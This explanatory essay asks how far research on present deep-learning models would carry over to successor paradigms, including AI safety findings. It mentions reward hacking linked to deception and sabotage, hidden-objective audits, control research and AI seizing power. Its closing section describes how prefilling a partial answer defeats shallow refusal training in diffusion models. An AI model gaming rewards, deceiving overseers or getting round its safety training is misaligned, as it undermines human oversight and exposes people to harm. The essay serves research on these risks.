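# How a Successor to Deep Learning Could Differ, and What We Could Still Infer from Present Models

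## What is the deep learning paradigm, and in what ways could a successor depart from it?

Deep learning is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older methods relied on rules written by programmers. Its central object is the neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network does well at some measurable task. Researchers built the first networks in the 1950s, and since about 2010 they have made them very large and "deep", meaning they have many layers. The leading AI systems of late 2026 all belong to this family and share a more specific recipe, in which a network first learns to predict human-made text and then improves through feedback and rewards.

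Some researchers doubt that the same recipe will produce the leading AI systems of the future. Their doubt matters because nearly everything researchers know about how advanced AI behaves comes from experiments on current systems. If engineers build later systems differently, only some of that knowledge will still apply. We need to know the parts of the recipe before we can tell which knowledge that is.

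### How a present model is made

In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) describes a very small but complete example of deep learning, a 200-line program that learns from about 32,000 first names and then invents new ones. It has 4,192 weights. Models like ChatGPT have hundreds of billions, but the steps are the same.

To process the name "emma", the program first cuts it into tokens, the units that a network reads. Here a token is a single letter or a marker for the start or end of a name, which makes 27 possible tokens. Each token has its own list of 16 weights, as does each position in the name, and the program adds the token's list to the position's list. The sum passes through the network's one layer, which has two halves. In the attention half, the network compares the current letter with the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that match best. At the second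 "m", for example, it could detect that a vowel came two letters before. In the feed-forward half, the network expands the 16 numbers to 64, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 16 numbers again. Engineers call a network that alternates these two steps a transformer. The network outputs 27 probabilities, one for each token that might come next.

The weights start as random numbers, so at first every token gets a probability of about 1 in 27. To improve on that, training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are. This is the loss, and for "emma" it averages over five predictions:

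L = −(1/5) [log p(e | start) + log p(m | e) + log p(m | em) + log p(a | emm) + log p(end | emma)]

A correct prediction made with full certainty adds nothing to the loss. A correct token to which the network gave almost no probability adds a great deal. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss, then yields a slope for each of the 4,192 weights: how far the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope,

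w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. (Karpathy's code uses a common refinement called Adam, which averages the slopes over recent steps and adjusts the step size for each weight.) The program repeats this with the next name, and the next. When the slopes come from one example or a small batch at a time, as they do here, the method goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent.

After training on 1,000 names, only 3% of the list, the loss has dropped from about 3.3 to about 2.37. This means the probability the network typically assigns to the right token has risen from 1 in 27 to roughly 1 in 11. The gain is modest, but drawing letters one after another from the network's predictions, with the weights frozen, now produces names like "kamon", "vialan" and "karia".

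A leading model differs from this toy mainly in size. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence provides the clearest view of one, because it published its data, code and training logs along with the finished models. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) has 379 billion weights in 61 layers, about ninety million times as many as the name generator. Its vocabulary has some 250,000 tokens, most of them longer than a letter. Karpathy's program updates its weights after each name, while the K2 Team's program updated its weights 450,000 times, once after every 34 million tokens of text. This stage, called pretraining, accounts for most of the computation and most of the model's knowledge.

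The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes the usual order. Engineers start with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same loss but replaces the documents with sample conversations. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Since human verdicts are slow and expensive, engineers often train a second network to predict them and use its scores instead, though flattery and padding can raise those scores. Finally, the model is trained on tasks that an ordinary program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. With the name generator, one could ask parents which of two names they liked better, or write a line of code that rewards any name of six letters. Either way, training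 adjusts the weights to make rewarded output more probable, and the slopes still come from backpropagation.

Laboratories order these training stages differently. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of their largest model, including one for web search and one for scientific reasoning. They then merged the copies' weights into a single model and only afterward fine-tuned it on demonstrations.

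The finished model needs other software before anyone can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Software can also run a model in a loop with a browser, a memory and other tools, making it an agent that works through a task over many steps. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, which stay the same until the developer releases an update.

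### How wide is the paradigm?

People who argue over whether AI needs a new paradigm often disagree, without noticing, about what the old one is.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers define the current paradigm very broadly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the most skilled people across a wide range of non-physical work. They assume that the current paradigm will continue until then, and they define it by the scaling up of computation and data, the use of learning and search to turn that computation into ability, and algorithmic innovations that make learning and search more efficient. Search means trying out many possible moves or answers before settling on one. The definition doesn't mention neural networks, and deep learning comes in only as the method behind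 the best results so far. The paradigm also includes the tools and agent software around a model.

This definition is so wide that few serious proposals fall outside it, though a system of hand-written rules would. That makes it easy to assume the paradigm will continue, but we would then learn little from that about what the next system will look like inside. Elsewhere in the same document, Shah and colleagues narrow their scope to foundation models, which are large, broadly trained models, whose abilities come from gradient descent. They also favour safety measures that fit easily into the existing training pipeline. They accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if the field abandoned the paradigm. But a system could meet the wide definition, by learning and searching at great scale, and still not fit that pipeline.

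A narrower definition is based on the training process. A system belongs to the present type if it was pretrained on a large body of data about the world, in language or any other form, and then fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning, using stochastic gradient descent in both stages. It need not be a transformer, but the order of the stages matters. A system that learned to pursue goals before it acquired broad knowledge would not qualify, even if its network were identical to a present one.

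In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the view that AGI is too distant to worry about because large language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He grants the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument and asks how new it would have to be. Any future system shares some ancestor with today's models, so the answer depends on how recent that ancestor is in a family tree of discoveries: neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long written reasoning before an answer in 2024. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Even prominent sceptics expect a successor to branch off fairly late. By Alexander's account, Yann LeCun expects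 that the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

Alexander also draws conclusions about timing, which require further assumptions about how often big discoveries arrive. The tree is useful without those conclusions. It allows more than a yes or no answer to "is this a new paradigm?", and it shows that someone can reject language models and still expect their successor to share a lot with them. Its weakness is that the branches are of different kinds. The transformer is a network design, human feedback is a training method, and long reasoning is largely a way of using a network. Engineers can replace the transformer (2017) and keep human feedback (2022) and long reasoning (2024), whereas an animal lineage can't replace an early branch and keep the later ones. The resulting system would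 have no single date at which it split from the old ones.

The definitions can classify the same proposal differently. Suppose someone builds a general-purpose system that learns only by acting in simulated worlds and collecting rewards, with no human text. As a precedent, a go program reached superhuman strength in 2017 purely by playing against itself. Shah and colleagues would place such a system squarely within the current paradigm, and they use reinforcement learning in go as one of their main examples of it. Under the training-process definition, the system is a successor because it never went through pretraining. On Alexander's tree, its common ancestor with ChatGPT dates from 2017 if its network is a transformer and from about 2010 if it is some other deep network.

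Or suppose that a thousand copies of a present model work together as a kind of firm, which can do things that no single copy can. The firm descends directly from today's chatbots, and DeepMind's definition covers the software that connects the copies. The training-process definition is awkward to apply, because every copy qualifies but the firm as a whole was never trained.

### The parts that could change

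It is more informative to consider each part of the deep learning recipe separately. A successor is any future way of building leading AI systems that departs from the present recipe in at least one part, and a dimension is a part that could change while the others stay fixed. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys the alternatives that researchers have already tried for several of these dimensions.

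| Dimension | Present setting | Possible alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: the plan of computation, fixed before training | Transformer | Layers that compress the past into a running summary; networks that settle into an equilibrium |
| Training objective: the quantity that training raises or lowers | Error in predicting the next token, then reward | Error in restoring hidden parts of the input; error in predicting an abstract description of what comes next |
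| Data source | Human records, with a growing share of model-written text | Sensors; the system's own actions |
| Learning rule: how each weight changes after an example | Backpropagation with gradient descent | Rules that use only signals near the weight; random variation and selection |
| Time of learning | Before release, with occasional updates | Continuously, during use |
| Substrate: the physical hardware | Digital chips, mostly graphics processors | Analog chips; brain-like chips that signal in pulses |
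| Form of what the system learns | Weights | Programs, rules or proofs, alone or joined to a network |
| Composition | One main model inside ordinary software | Many models and tools whose joint behaviour does most of the work |

Two pairs of rows are easy to confuse. One is the objective and the data source, which can change separately even though the phrase "predicting human text" names both. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a Swiss project, took language models that had learned from text alone and taught them to handle images and sound. The team converted pictures and recordings into tokens, added about 135,000 new entries to the vocabulary, and went on training the models to predict the next token. The data changed a good deal, while the objective and the architecture stayed the same. With the name generator, we could do the reverse by keeping the 32,000 names but blanking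 out a letter in the middle of each and training the network to restore it. In reward training, the two tend to change together, since the model learns from its own attempts (a new source) and towards a higher score (a new objective). That makes it harder to tell which of them caused any change in behaviour that follows.

Architecture and learning rule are separate for a similar reason. An architecture fixes how a network gets from input to output, and a learning rule fixes how its weights change afterwards. Al Mubasher and Awad discuss spiking networks, whose units send brief all-or-nothing pulses as nerve cells do. A pulse has no usable slope, so researchers who train these networks by backpropagation replace it with a smooth approximation. Others drop backpropagation and can train the same network by letting each connection strengthen or weaken according to the timing of the pulses at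 its two ends.

The distinction matters because architectures have changed much faster than the methods that train them. Al Mubasher and Awad find a wide range of architectures in use, whereas the training methods used at the largest scales are still backpropagation or its close relatives. An announcement of a radically new architecture therefore usually concerns only one row of the table. The rows do constrain each other somewhat, since an architecture determines which slopes or local signals a learning rule can use, and the available hardware favours some rules over others.

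Changes within a row can also be partial, and several are under way. The K2 Team produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, and Anthropic lists synthetic data among the training material of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, so "human text" already only approximately describes where present models get their data. In one of its mid-sized models, the K2 Team also replaced a fixed calculation inside attention with a choice of 4 from a set of 64, made separately for each token. The team still calls the result a transformer, and most people would too. It also fitted some of its finished models with add-on modules for diffusion, a different way of generating text, which speed up output by as much as 2.2 times.

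The transformer's design makes this sort of piecemeal change easy. Each block adds its result to a running total without replacing it, so an engineer can insert a new kind of block into a working model, continue training, and later remove some of the old ones. After a few rounds of this, whether the model is still a transformer may be a matter of degree.

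## When does a finding about present models carry over to a different kind of system?

Researchers infer at least four kinds of thing from present models, and a change of design can spoil one kind while leaving another intact.

Some inferences are about capability trends, such as that networks pretrained on more data need fewer examples to learn a new task, and others are about behavioural tendencies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that steps to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, also reduced deception and sabotage. An OpenAI employee took this as evidence that the problem of making AI safe is solvable. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025), a blog post about the result, calls it hopeful news but is less optimistic about what it implies for AI in general.

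Researchers also draw conclusions about internal structure. For example, they can describe much of a language model's activity as a large set of components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Finally, they develop research methods. In one experiment, a team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. That design isn't a claim about models, so it carries over to a successor if researchers can rerun it there. The method would still carry over even if the earlier result didn't and the investigators no longer found the objective.

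### The dependency test

A finding carries over if its cause in present models remains after the change, so we should ask which dimension that cause depends on. Karpathy's name generator produces names like "kamon" because it learned from a list of first names. A different network trained on the same list would still produce first names, but the same network trained on a list of rivers would not. The cause therefore depends on the data source and hardly at all on the architecture.

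With large systems the cause is rarely so obvious, and finding it takes experiments. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, investigated a weakness in programs that play go far better than any person. An opponent can get such a program to build a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capture the whole ring. Human players can learn to do this too. In earlier work, an attacking program won 97% of its games this way against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source go program.

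KataGo used a convolutional network, which examines small patches of the board and combines the results, so it may not have recognized a large ring properly. Tseng and colleagues built a professional-strength version around a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly, but the same kind of attack beat it. Since the fault was not specific to convolution, they now suspect self-play, the training method in which a program plays only against copies of itself and may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. If they are right, the weakness would persist in other architectures but might disappear if the training data came from a different source. This is still only a suspicion, because the two versions had other things in common, such as learning by gradient descent.

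### Putting numbers on it

Usually we can't be sure whether a change removes the cause, and some simple arithmetic shows how much that doubt costs. Suppose we are 95% confident that a finding holds for a successor if its cause survives, and 30% confident if it doesn't. (The second figure is above zero because something else in the new system might produce the same result.) If p is the chance that the change removes the cause, then

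confidence = 0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p

When p is 0.2, confidence is 0.82. When p is 0.7, confidence falls to about 0.50, little better than a coin toss. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that a finding can be well established for present models and still be a poor guide to a successor. More experiments on present models raise the 0.95 slightly, but they are much more useful if they help us estimate p.

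Now suppose a successor differs in four ways, each with an independent 0.2 chance of removing the cause. The cause survives all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and confidence drops to about 0.57. Together, four changes that each looked fairly harmless lower confidence nearly as much as one that looked serious.

Real changes are not independent, however, because engineers often make one as a result of another, as when a new kind of chip favours a new learning rule. If either all four changes remove the cause or none does, the chance of losing it is still 0.2 and confidence stays at 0.82. If at most one of them ever removes it, the chances add up to 0.8 and confidence falls to 0.43. So even someone who knew all four chances exactly could only place confidence between 0.43 and 0.82.

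A worse difficulty is that changes can interact. A model might flatter its users both because it learned from people who flatter and because human raters rewarded it for flattery, with either reason being enough. Experimenters who changed only the data or only the reward would find that the flattery persisted, and might wrongly predict that it would also persist in a successor that changed both. Multiplying the chances that a finding survives each single change can't reveal this, because each chance assumes that the rest of the recipe stays the same. Tseng and colleagues could learn something from swapping the network because they had a working go program before and after the swap. When a successor changes several parts at once, there may be no working system with only some of those changes to test.

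### Steinhardt's case that findings generalise far

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2022 that we can still learn a lot about successors from experiments on present models. Steinhardt had earlier written that neural networks acquire new abilities abruptly as they grow, which makes current trends an unreliable guide to the future. But many findings, Steinhardt now argued, had held up through such changes.

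One case was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets them wrong. Researchers discovered them in 2013, before large-scale pretraining and before networks could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and Steinhardt still knew of no neural network that was immune to them. Adversarial training, which means including such inputs in the training data, had remained the main partial remedy. Data efficiency was another case. From about 2016, papers showed that pretrained networks needed less data for a new task than networks starting from random weights, and that more and better pretraining widened the gap.

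Steinhardt's last example was more of a prediction that a network good at its task will respond in one of a few plausible ways when it meets a situation unlike its training data. A model that has only seen American photographs may ignore the text on a French street sign or mistake the sign for a similar American one, but it won't do something random. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 10 for exactly what the designers intended, Steinhardt put neural networks at about 8. This matters for safety because "do what people want" and "fool the people giving the rewards" may then be two of a few natural options, and a little extra information could be enough to pick out the right one. Steinhardt thought this information would have to come from looking inside the network, since a deceptive model's outputs could look just like an honest one's.

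Deep learning was a young field, so Steinhardt also looked to biology. From about 1940, Max Delbrück, Salvador Luria and other members of the "phage group" studied bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, because they were the simplest living systems available. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used phages to provide key evidence that genes are made of DNA, although some biologists had doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about complex organisms. The group's work also led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA, on which genetic engineering depends.

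All life has a common ancestor, so it is less surprising that bacteria and people work alike. Steinhardt partly accepted this objection but replied that shared ancestry doesn't guarantee shared mechanisms, since some bacteria have circular genomes and people don't. There was always a reason a finding generalised, but the reason was often obvious only afterwards.

A commenter replied that the phage group already knew a lot about the organisms they cared about and could look for mechanisms that bacteria shared with those organisms. Researchers studying present models to learn about future AI are more like aliens who have only ever seen the bacterium *E. coli* and want to predict what Earth's intelligent inhabitants are like. The aliens might conclude that these inhabitants reproduce by splitting in two and sense their surroundings mainly through chemical gradients.

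In the history of the gene, one finding from simple organisms carried over to people and another did not. Studies of bacteria and their viruses showed that genes are made of DNA, which is also true of ours. Bertil Daneholt, in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1993 Nobel Prize in medicine, recalled that early studies of these organisms had also shown each gene to be one continuous stretch of DNA. Biologists generally assumed that this was true of all organisms. In 1977, Richard Roberts and Phillip Sharp independently discovered that genes in higher organisms can come in separate pieces, and biologists soon found that most do, including ours. The dependency test would have helped only someone who knew why bacterial genes come in one piece.

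Roberts and Sharp also made their discovery in a virus, but this one infects the human respiratory tract and so uses the machinery of complex cells. A simple system can be a good guide to a complex one if the two share the part being studied.

### What has happened to the examples since

Adversarial examples have persisted through several more changes to AI. *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending models that handle both images and text, reports that these models are still highly vulnerable and that most defences still rely on some form of extra training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model made such models more robust. It also describes an apparent exception from 2023, when Carlini and colleagues found that language models trained on human feedback often withstood text-only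 attacks. They attributed this to weak attack methods rather than real robustness.

Further training has only partly fixed the weakness. KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training, and Tseng and colleagues added nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program learned to defend against them. The final program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But a newly trained attacker, using less than 5% as much computation as the program had, beat it in 81% of games with another variation on the ring, even when the program could search much more than it needed to for superhuman play. This result also counts somewhat against Steinhardt's prediction about unfamiliar situations, since a program that was superhuman at its task had seen many examples of the danger and still didn't learn the general idea. However, the prediction requires reasonably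 diverse training data, and Tseng and colleagues name a lack of diversity as one of the two main gaps.

Go programs and image classifiers are both vulnerable to attacks that take little effort, even though they differ in architecture, objective and data source. The vulnerability therefore probably doesn't depend on a particular choice of any of these three. There is much less evidence about whether it depends on the learning rule, because nearly all of these systems learned by backpropagation.

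Training has become more data-efficient than most people would have guessed in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a small language model that had already learned from a lot of mathematics and trained it with rewards on a single problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a single problem that improved reasoning across several disciplines more than larger datasets did.

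A single problem can't have taught the model much mathematics. One problem that worked well on its own was about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model was already very likely to get every step right except the final cube root, and the answer that earned rewards, 12.8, was slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model largely had the ability before the reward training began. They also found that, with some problems, most of the gain may come from getting the model to present its answers in the right format. Training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score by 27 points. Learning from one example still took a lot of computation, since the model attempted the same problem 1,024 times at each step of training.

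This makes Steinhardt's trend look stronger and its cause clearer. A model can learn from one example because it has already done most of its learning in pretraining. We would have no reason to expect the same efficiency from a successor that skipped pretraining, such as one that learned only by acting in simulated worlds.

### What researchers could reuse

Tim Hua, an AI safety researcher, makes a more practical case for studying present models. He argues that a surprising amount of today's safety research would apply directly to the first AI able to seize power, even if that AI is not a language model. He assumes that the new system is at least as capable as present models but not vastly more capable than humans, and that people can train it to do specific things.

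Tests of behaviour alone are the easiest to reuse. An evaluation of dangerous abilities, or of whether a system pretends to share its trainers' goals, requires only that we can give the system inputs and observe its outputs. Much of the software for running these tests would also work unchanged.

Hua also expects some methods for studying a model's internals to transfer, especially sparse decomposition, which breaks activity down into components that are mostly inactive. Any general system knows far more than it needs for the task at hand, so most of its knowledge should be unused at any moment, whatever its architecture. People can also follow a few active components more easily than thousands. Some evidence from networks of different designs suggests that different systems learn similar representations of the same world. If so, researchers might be able to translate a new system's components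 into ones they already understand from language models.

Experimental designs could transfer too. Researchers could train a new system to have a hidden objective and see whether auditors find it, or place it in tasks that allow cheating and see what else it learns to do. The main exception is research on written reasoning, which is of no use if the system doesn't write its reasoning down. A commenter added that much research on control, which aims to stop an AI from doing harm even if it tries to, assumes even less than Hua does, because it depends only on the AI being a computer program. By the dependency test, such work should still apply after almost any change, as should findings that follow from optimisation of any kind.

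Hua points out that present models will probably help build their successors and could monitor them, so it matters whether present models are trustworthy, even if nothing learned about their internals applies to those successors.

Hua's main worry is that other systems may generalise differently. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models might not predict how another system behaves at all. Researchers also study bad behaviour by training it into a model, and in a new kind of system this trained behaviour might differ more from what would arise naturally than it does in present models.

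A test is useful because its score predicts how a system will behave elsewhere, but the evidence for that link comes only from present models. Researchers could therefore give a new kind of system the same questions and not know what its answers imply about its behaviour outside the test. Rerunning the experiment on the new system doesn't solve this by itself. Before relying on the test, researchers would have to compare its results with the system's behaviour in realistic conditions, and they hope never to observe the most dangerous behaviour there.

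### Would today's work survive all the way to superintelligence?

Hua deliberately leaves out wildly superhuman systems. People on an AI safety forum discussed at length whether present work could still apply after the paradigm changes that might come before such systems.

One participant defended present work by arguing that many fields advance through small improvements that combine easily. Better data, network designs and hardware mostly add to each other, and even a large architectural change can keep most of the old components. Paradigm changes sometimes make earlier work useless, but it isn't obvious that this will happen in AI safety before AI takes over the research from people.

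A critic replied that fields progress in this way only after someone has solved their central problem, which nobody has done in AI safety. The critic thought it extremely obvious that the paradigm would change before superintelligence, and could think of no present technique likely to survive the change. The defender agreed that a computer the size of a planet probably wouldn't run neural networks or reason in strings of English, but suggested that the first wildly superhuman systems might still come from scaled-up machine learning. The defender added that developers could even choose deep learning over a more competitive method so that their safety tools would still work, which the critic considered very unlikely.

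An essay on the same question compares present safety research to the sanitation problems of the 1890s, when New York had over a hundred thousand working horses. Their manure was a serious threat to public health, which ended because cars replaced horses, not because disposal methods improved. What people had learned about manure was still true but no longer mattered. Collisions were a danger both before and after the change, but the remedies that save lives now, such as airbags and traffic lights, would have made no sense to a cab driver in the 1890s. The dependency test can't detect either kind of obsolescence, since it checks only whether a finding would still be true.

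The forum participants disagreed most about whether people will need to judge safety research that applies beyond the present paradigm. The defender thought they might not, because they could hand the work over to AI systems whose judgement they had checked in other ways. The defender also thought careful use of present methods might reduce the risk of handing over to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%, or considerably lower. The critic saw this as a way to get killed by "slop", work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. The critic argued that an AI assistant could produce safety research that impressed its users but would fail at the next change of paradigm, and that only people who already understood what carries over could tell.

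## What would a different architecture change?

Architecture is the easiest part of deep learning to test, because researchers can swap the network while keeping backpropagation and much the same training text. They already have useful evidence on three departures from the transformer. State-space models replace attention with a running summary of the text so far, diffusion language models fill in an answer in any order, and some newer designs do part of their reasoning in hidden activity instead of written words.

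### How these designs compute

Because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples its work. A state-space model instead carries forward a fixed set of numbers, called the state, and updates it once per token. In Mamba, the most prominent design of this kind, each block first blends the current token with the few just before it. If c_i is that blend and h_i is the state after token i, the update is

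h_i = F_a(c_i) ∘ h_{i−1} + F_b(c_i)

Here F_a(c_i) is a set of factors that each preserve or shrink one number in the old state, and F_b(c_i) is the new information. If a factor stayed at 0.9, a token's contribution would fall to about a third after ten more tokens. But the factors depend on the current input, so the network can learn to keep a name in the state through a long passage and to clear the state when a document ends. When Karpathy's name generator reaches the second "m" of "emma", it can attend directly to the "e", whereas a Mamba version could use only what remained of the "e" in its state.

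A diffusion language model can use an ordinary transformer, except that each position sees the words on both sides of it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, describe the common version. During training, the program picks a random fraction λ, blanks out roughly that share of the tokens, and trains the network to restore them:

L = −(1/λ) × (sum over the blanks of log q(original token | text with blanks))

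Dividing by λ keeps heavily blanked texts from dominating training. To write an answer, the model starts with only blanks, predicts every position at once, fills in some of them (often the ones it is surest of) and repeats. For example, it might produce "\_m\_a" before "emma". This method changes both the training objective and the order of computation, so any new behaviour could come from either.

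The third departure concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that present models write out before they answer. Each written token becomes input to the next pass through the network. A looped transformer adds computation between tokens by running the same layers several times before it produces the next one. In continuous latent reasoning, the network's final activity, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, is fed back as the next input without being converted into a token. This can pass more information between steps, because one token from a vocabulary of 250,000 carries at most 18 bits, far less than the list can carry.

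### Do different networks learn the same features?

Mamba has no direct counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers, so researchers can't compare the two neuron by neuron. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) instead uses sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that learn to rebuild a model's activity from a few components at a time. This is the sparse decomposition Hua expects to transfer. The components, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as a word ending or a digit.

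The team compared Pythia, a transformer with 12 layers and 160 million weights, to a Mamba model with 24 layers and 130 million weights. Both had learned from the same text, split into the same tokens. At each layer, the autoencoders turned 768 numbers into 24,576 possible features. The team then ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it best. A correlation of 1 means two features rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

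The best matches between Pythia and Mamba features had an average similarity of 0.74. For comparison, the team measured how much similarity is lost without changing the architecture. Training the autoencoders twice on the same Pythia model gave 0.81, and comparing two Pythia models with different random starting weights gave 0.76. Changing the architecture therefore lowered similarity by only another 0.02, less than the 0.05 lost by training the same design again. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature from layer 4 of Pythia tended to match one around layer 8 of Mamba.

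The average hides a difference between simple and complex features. Features that respond to a single token often matched almost perfectly, while those that respond to a broader theme mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even between two Pythia models. The features safety researchers most want to find, such as those for deception, are presumably complex.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also traced one small mechanism. When "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, a language model tends to predict "Curie" next. Transformers do this with two attention heads, which are separate units of comparison within the attention half. The first records which token came before each token, and the second uses that record to find what followed "Marie" last time. Mamba has no attention heads. The team replaced parts of its activity with activity from an altered text and watched how the prediction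 changed. They found that the blending step in one layer combines "Marie" with "Curie" and stores the pair in the state, where the second "Marie" retrieves it. Mamba stores the pair one token late, and the team couldn't explain why.

The transformer and Mamba run the same algorithm using different components. Someone who knew the algorithm from transformers would know what to look for in Mamba, but a tool that inspects attention heads wouldn't work there because Mamba has none.

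In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic result. They classed 99.98% of Mamba's 12,288 features as strongly aligned with a feature in a 70-million-weight Pythia. They compared the two models' middle layers on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, recording only whether each feature was on or off. They measured alignment by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

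That is much weaker than it sounds, because "aligned" meant a score above 0.35, and the best pair in the study scored 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, a score of 0.41 means that they share about 58 of them. The team drew the threshold from the scores themselves and had no baseline for chance. How much this matters depends on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33, while two that were active on 1% would score about 0.005. Pythia also had nearly three times as many features as Mamba, so each Mamba feature had more possible matches. The study is compatible with the 2024 comparison but adds little support to it. Its most interesting suggestion, that Mamba groups unusual bits of formatting that Pythia keeps separate, is based on a single pair of features.

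### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models represent data more similarly as they get better at their tasks, even when their architectures, training data and objectives differ. The proposed reason is that they are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. Huh and colleagues named the idea after Plato, who thought that what we see are shadows of a single deeper reality. If they are right, much of what researchers learn about the insides of present models should carry over to almost any capable successor.

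Testing this requires comparing networks whose internal numbers have no common meaning, so researchers compare how each network relates inputs to one another. Neighbour overlap measures how many of the inputs closest to "cat" in one network are also among the closest in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, so it also reflects how much closer "cat" is to "dog" than to "car".

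*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) identifies two ways in which model size inflates similarity scores. Wider networks look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from: two 40-layer models have 1,600, while two 12-layer models have 144. The team corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs, which leaves only accidental similarity, and measuring how far the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the growth in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the growth in neighbour overlap remained. They propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs they represent as close to each other.

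Models might still be converging globally. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA, because it calibrates a maximum over layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Two networks could give each point the same neighbours but place those neighbours at different distances, even at close range.

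*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, found that networks with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Untrained networks can't be converging on a model of reality, so much of the raw similarity between transformers may come from their shared architecture. A successor with a different architecture would not share that part of the similarity. Comparing Pythia with Mamba largely avoids this problem, but both models learned from the same text, which could explain their agreement without reference to the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even real convergence between models doesn't establish that they have found a single underlying reality.

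*Convergence Without Understanding* also finds the agreement mainly in how models process their input, and finds it strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Hua's hope of translating a new system's components into familiar ones therefore has decent support for simple features of the input. There is much less reason to expect a ready-made translation for the steps by which the system reaches a decision.

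### Safety training when the first words needn't come first

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and in left-to-right models this training acts mostly on the first few words of the answer. Qi and colleagues called this shallow alignment. It follows naturally from the way such a model builds up the probability of an answer:

P(answer) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × …

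Even a model with no safety training is likely to refuse once its response opens with an apology. Safety training can therefore mostly succeed by making the apology likely, and it creates little pressure to change what the model would write after a different opening. If someone gets the model to begin differently, much of the protection is lost.

In that explanation, the model starts by writing the opening words of the answer. A diffusion model may instead settle the last sentence before the first.

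Jeung and colleagues measured how much safety training had changed the predictions of LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, at each step of writing. On 150 harmful prompts, the safety-trained model differed sharply from the version without safety training in the earliest steps, then came to resemble it. This happened whether the models filled the blanks from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Alignment was therefore still shallow in this design, but it was concentrated in the earliest steps rather than in the first words of the text. As a result, attacks that supplied a partly finished text succeeded more than 80% of the time.

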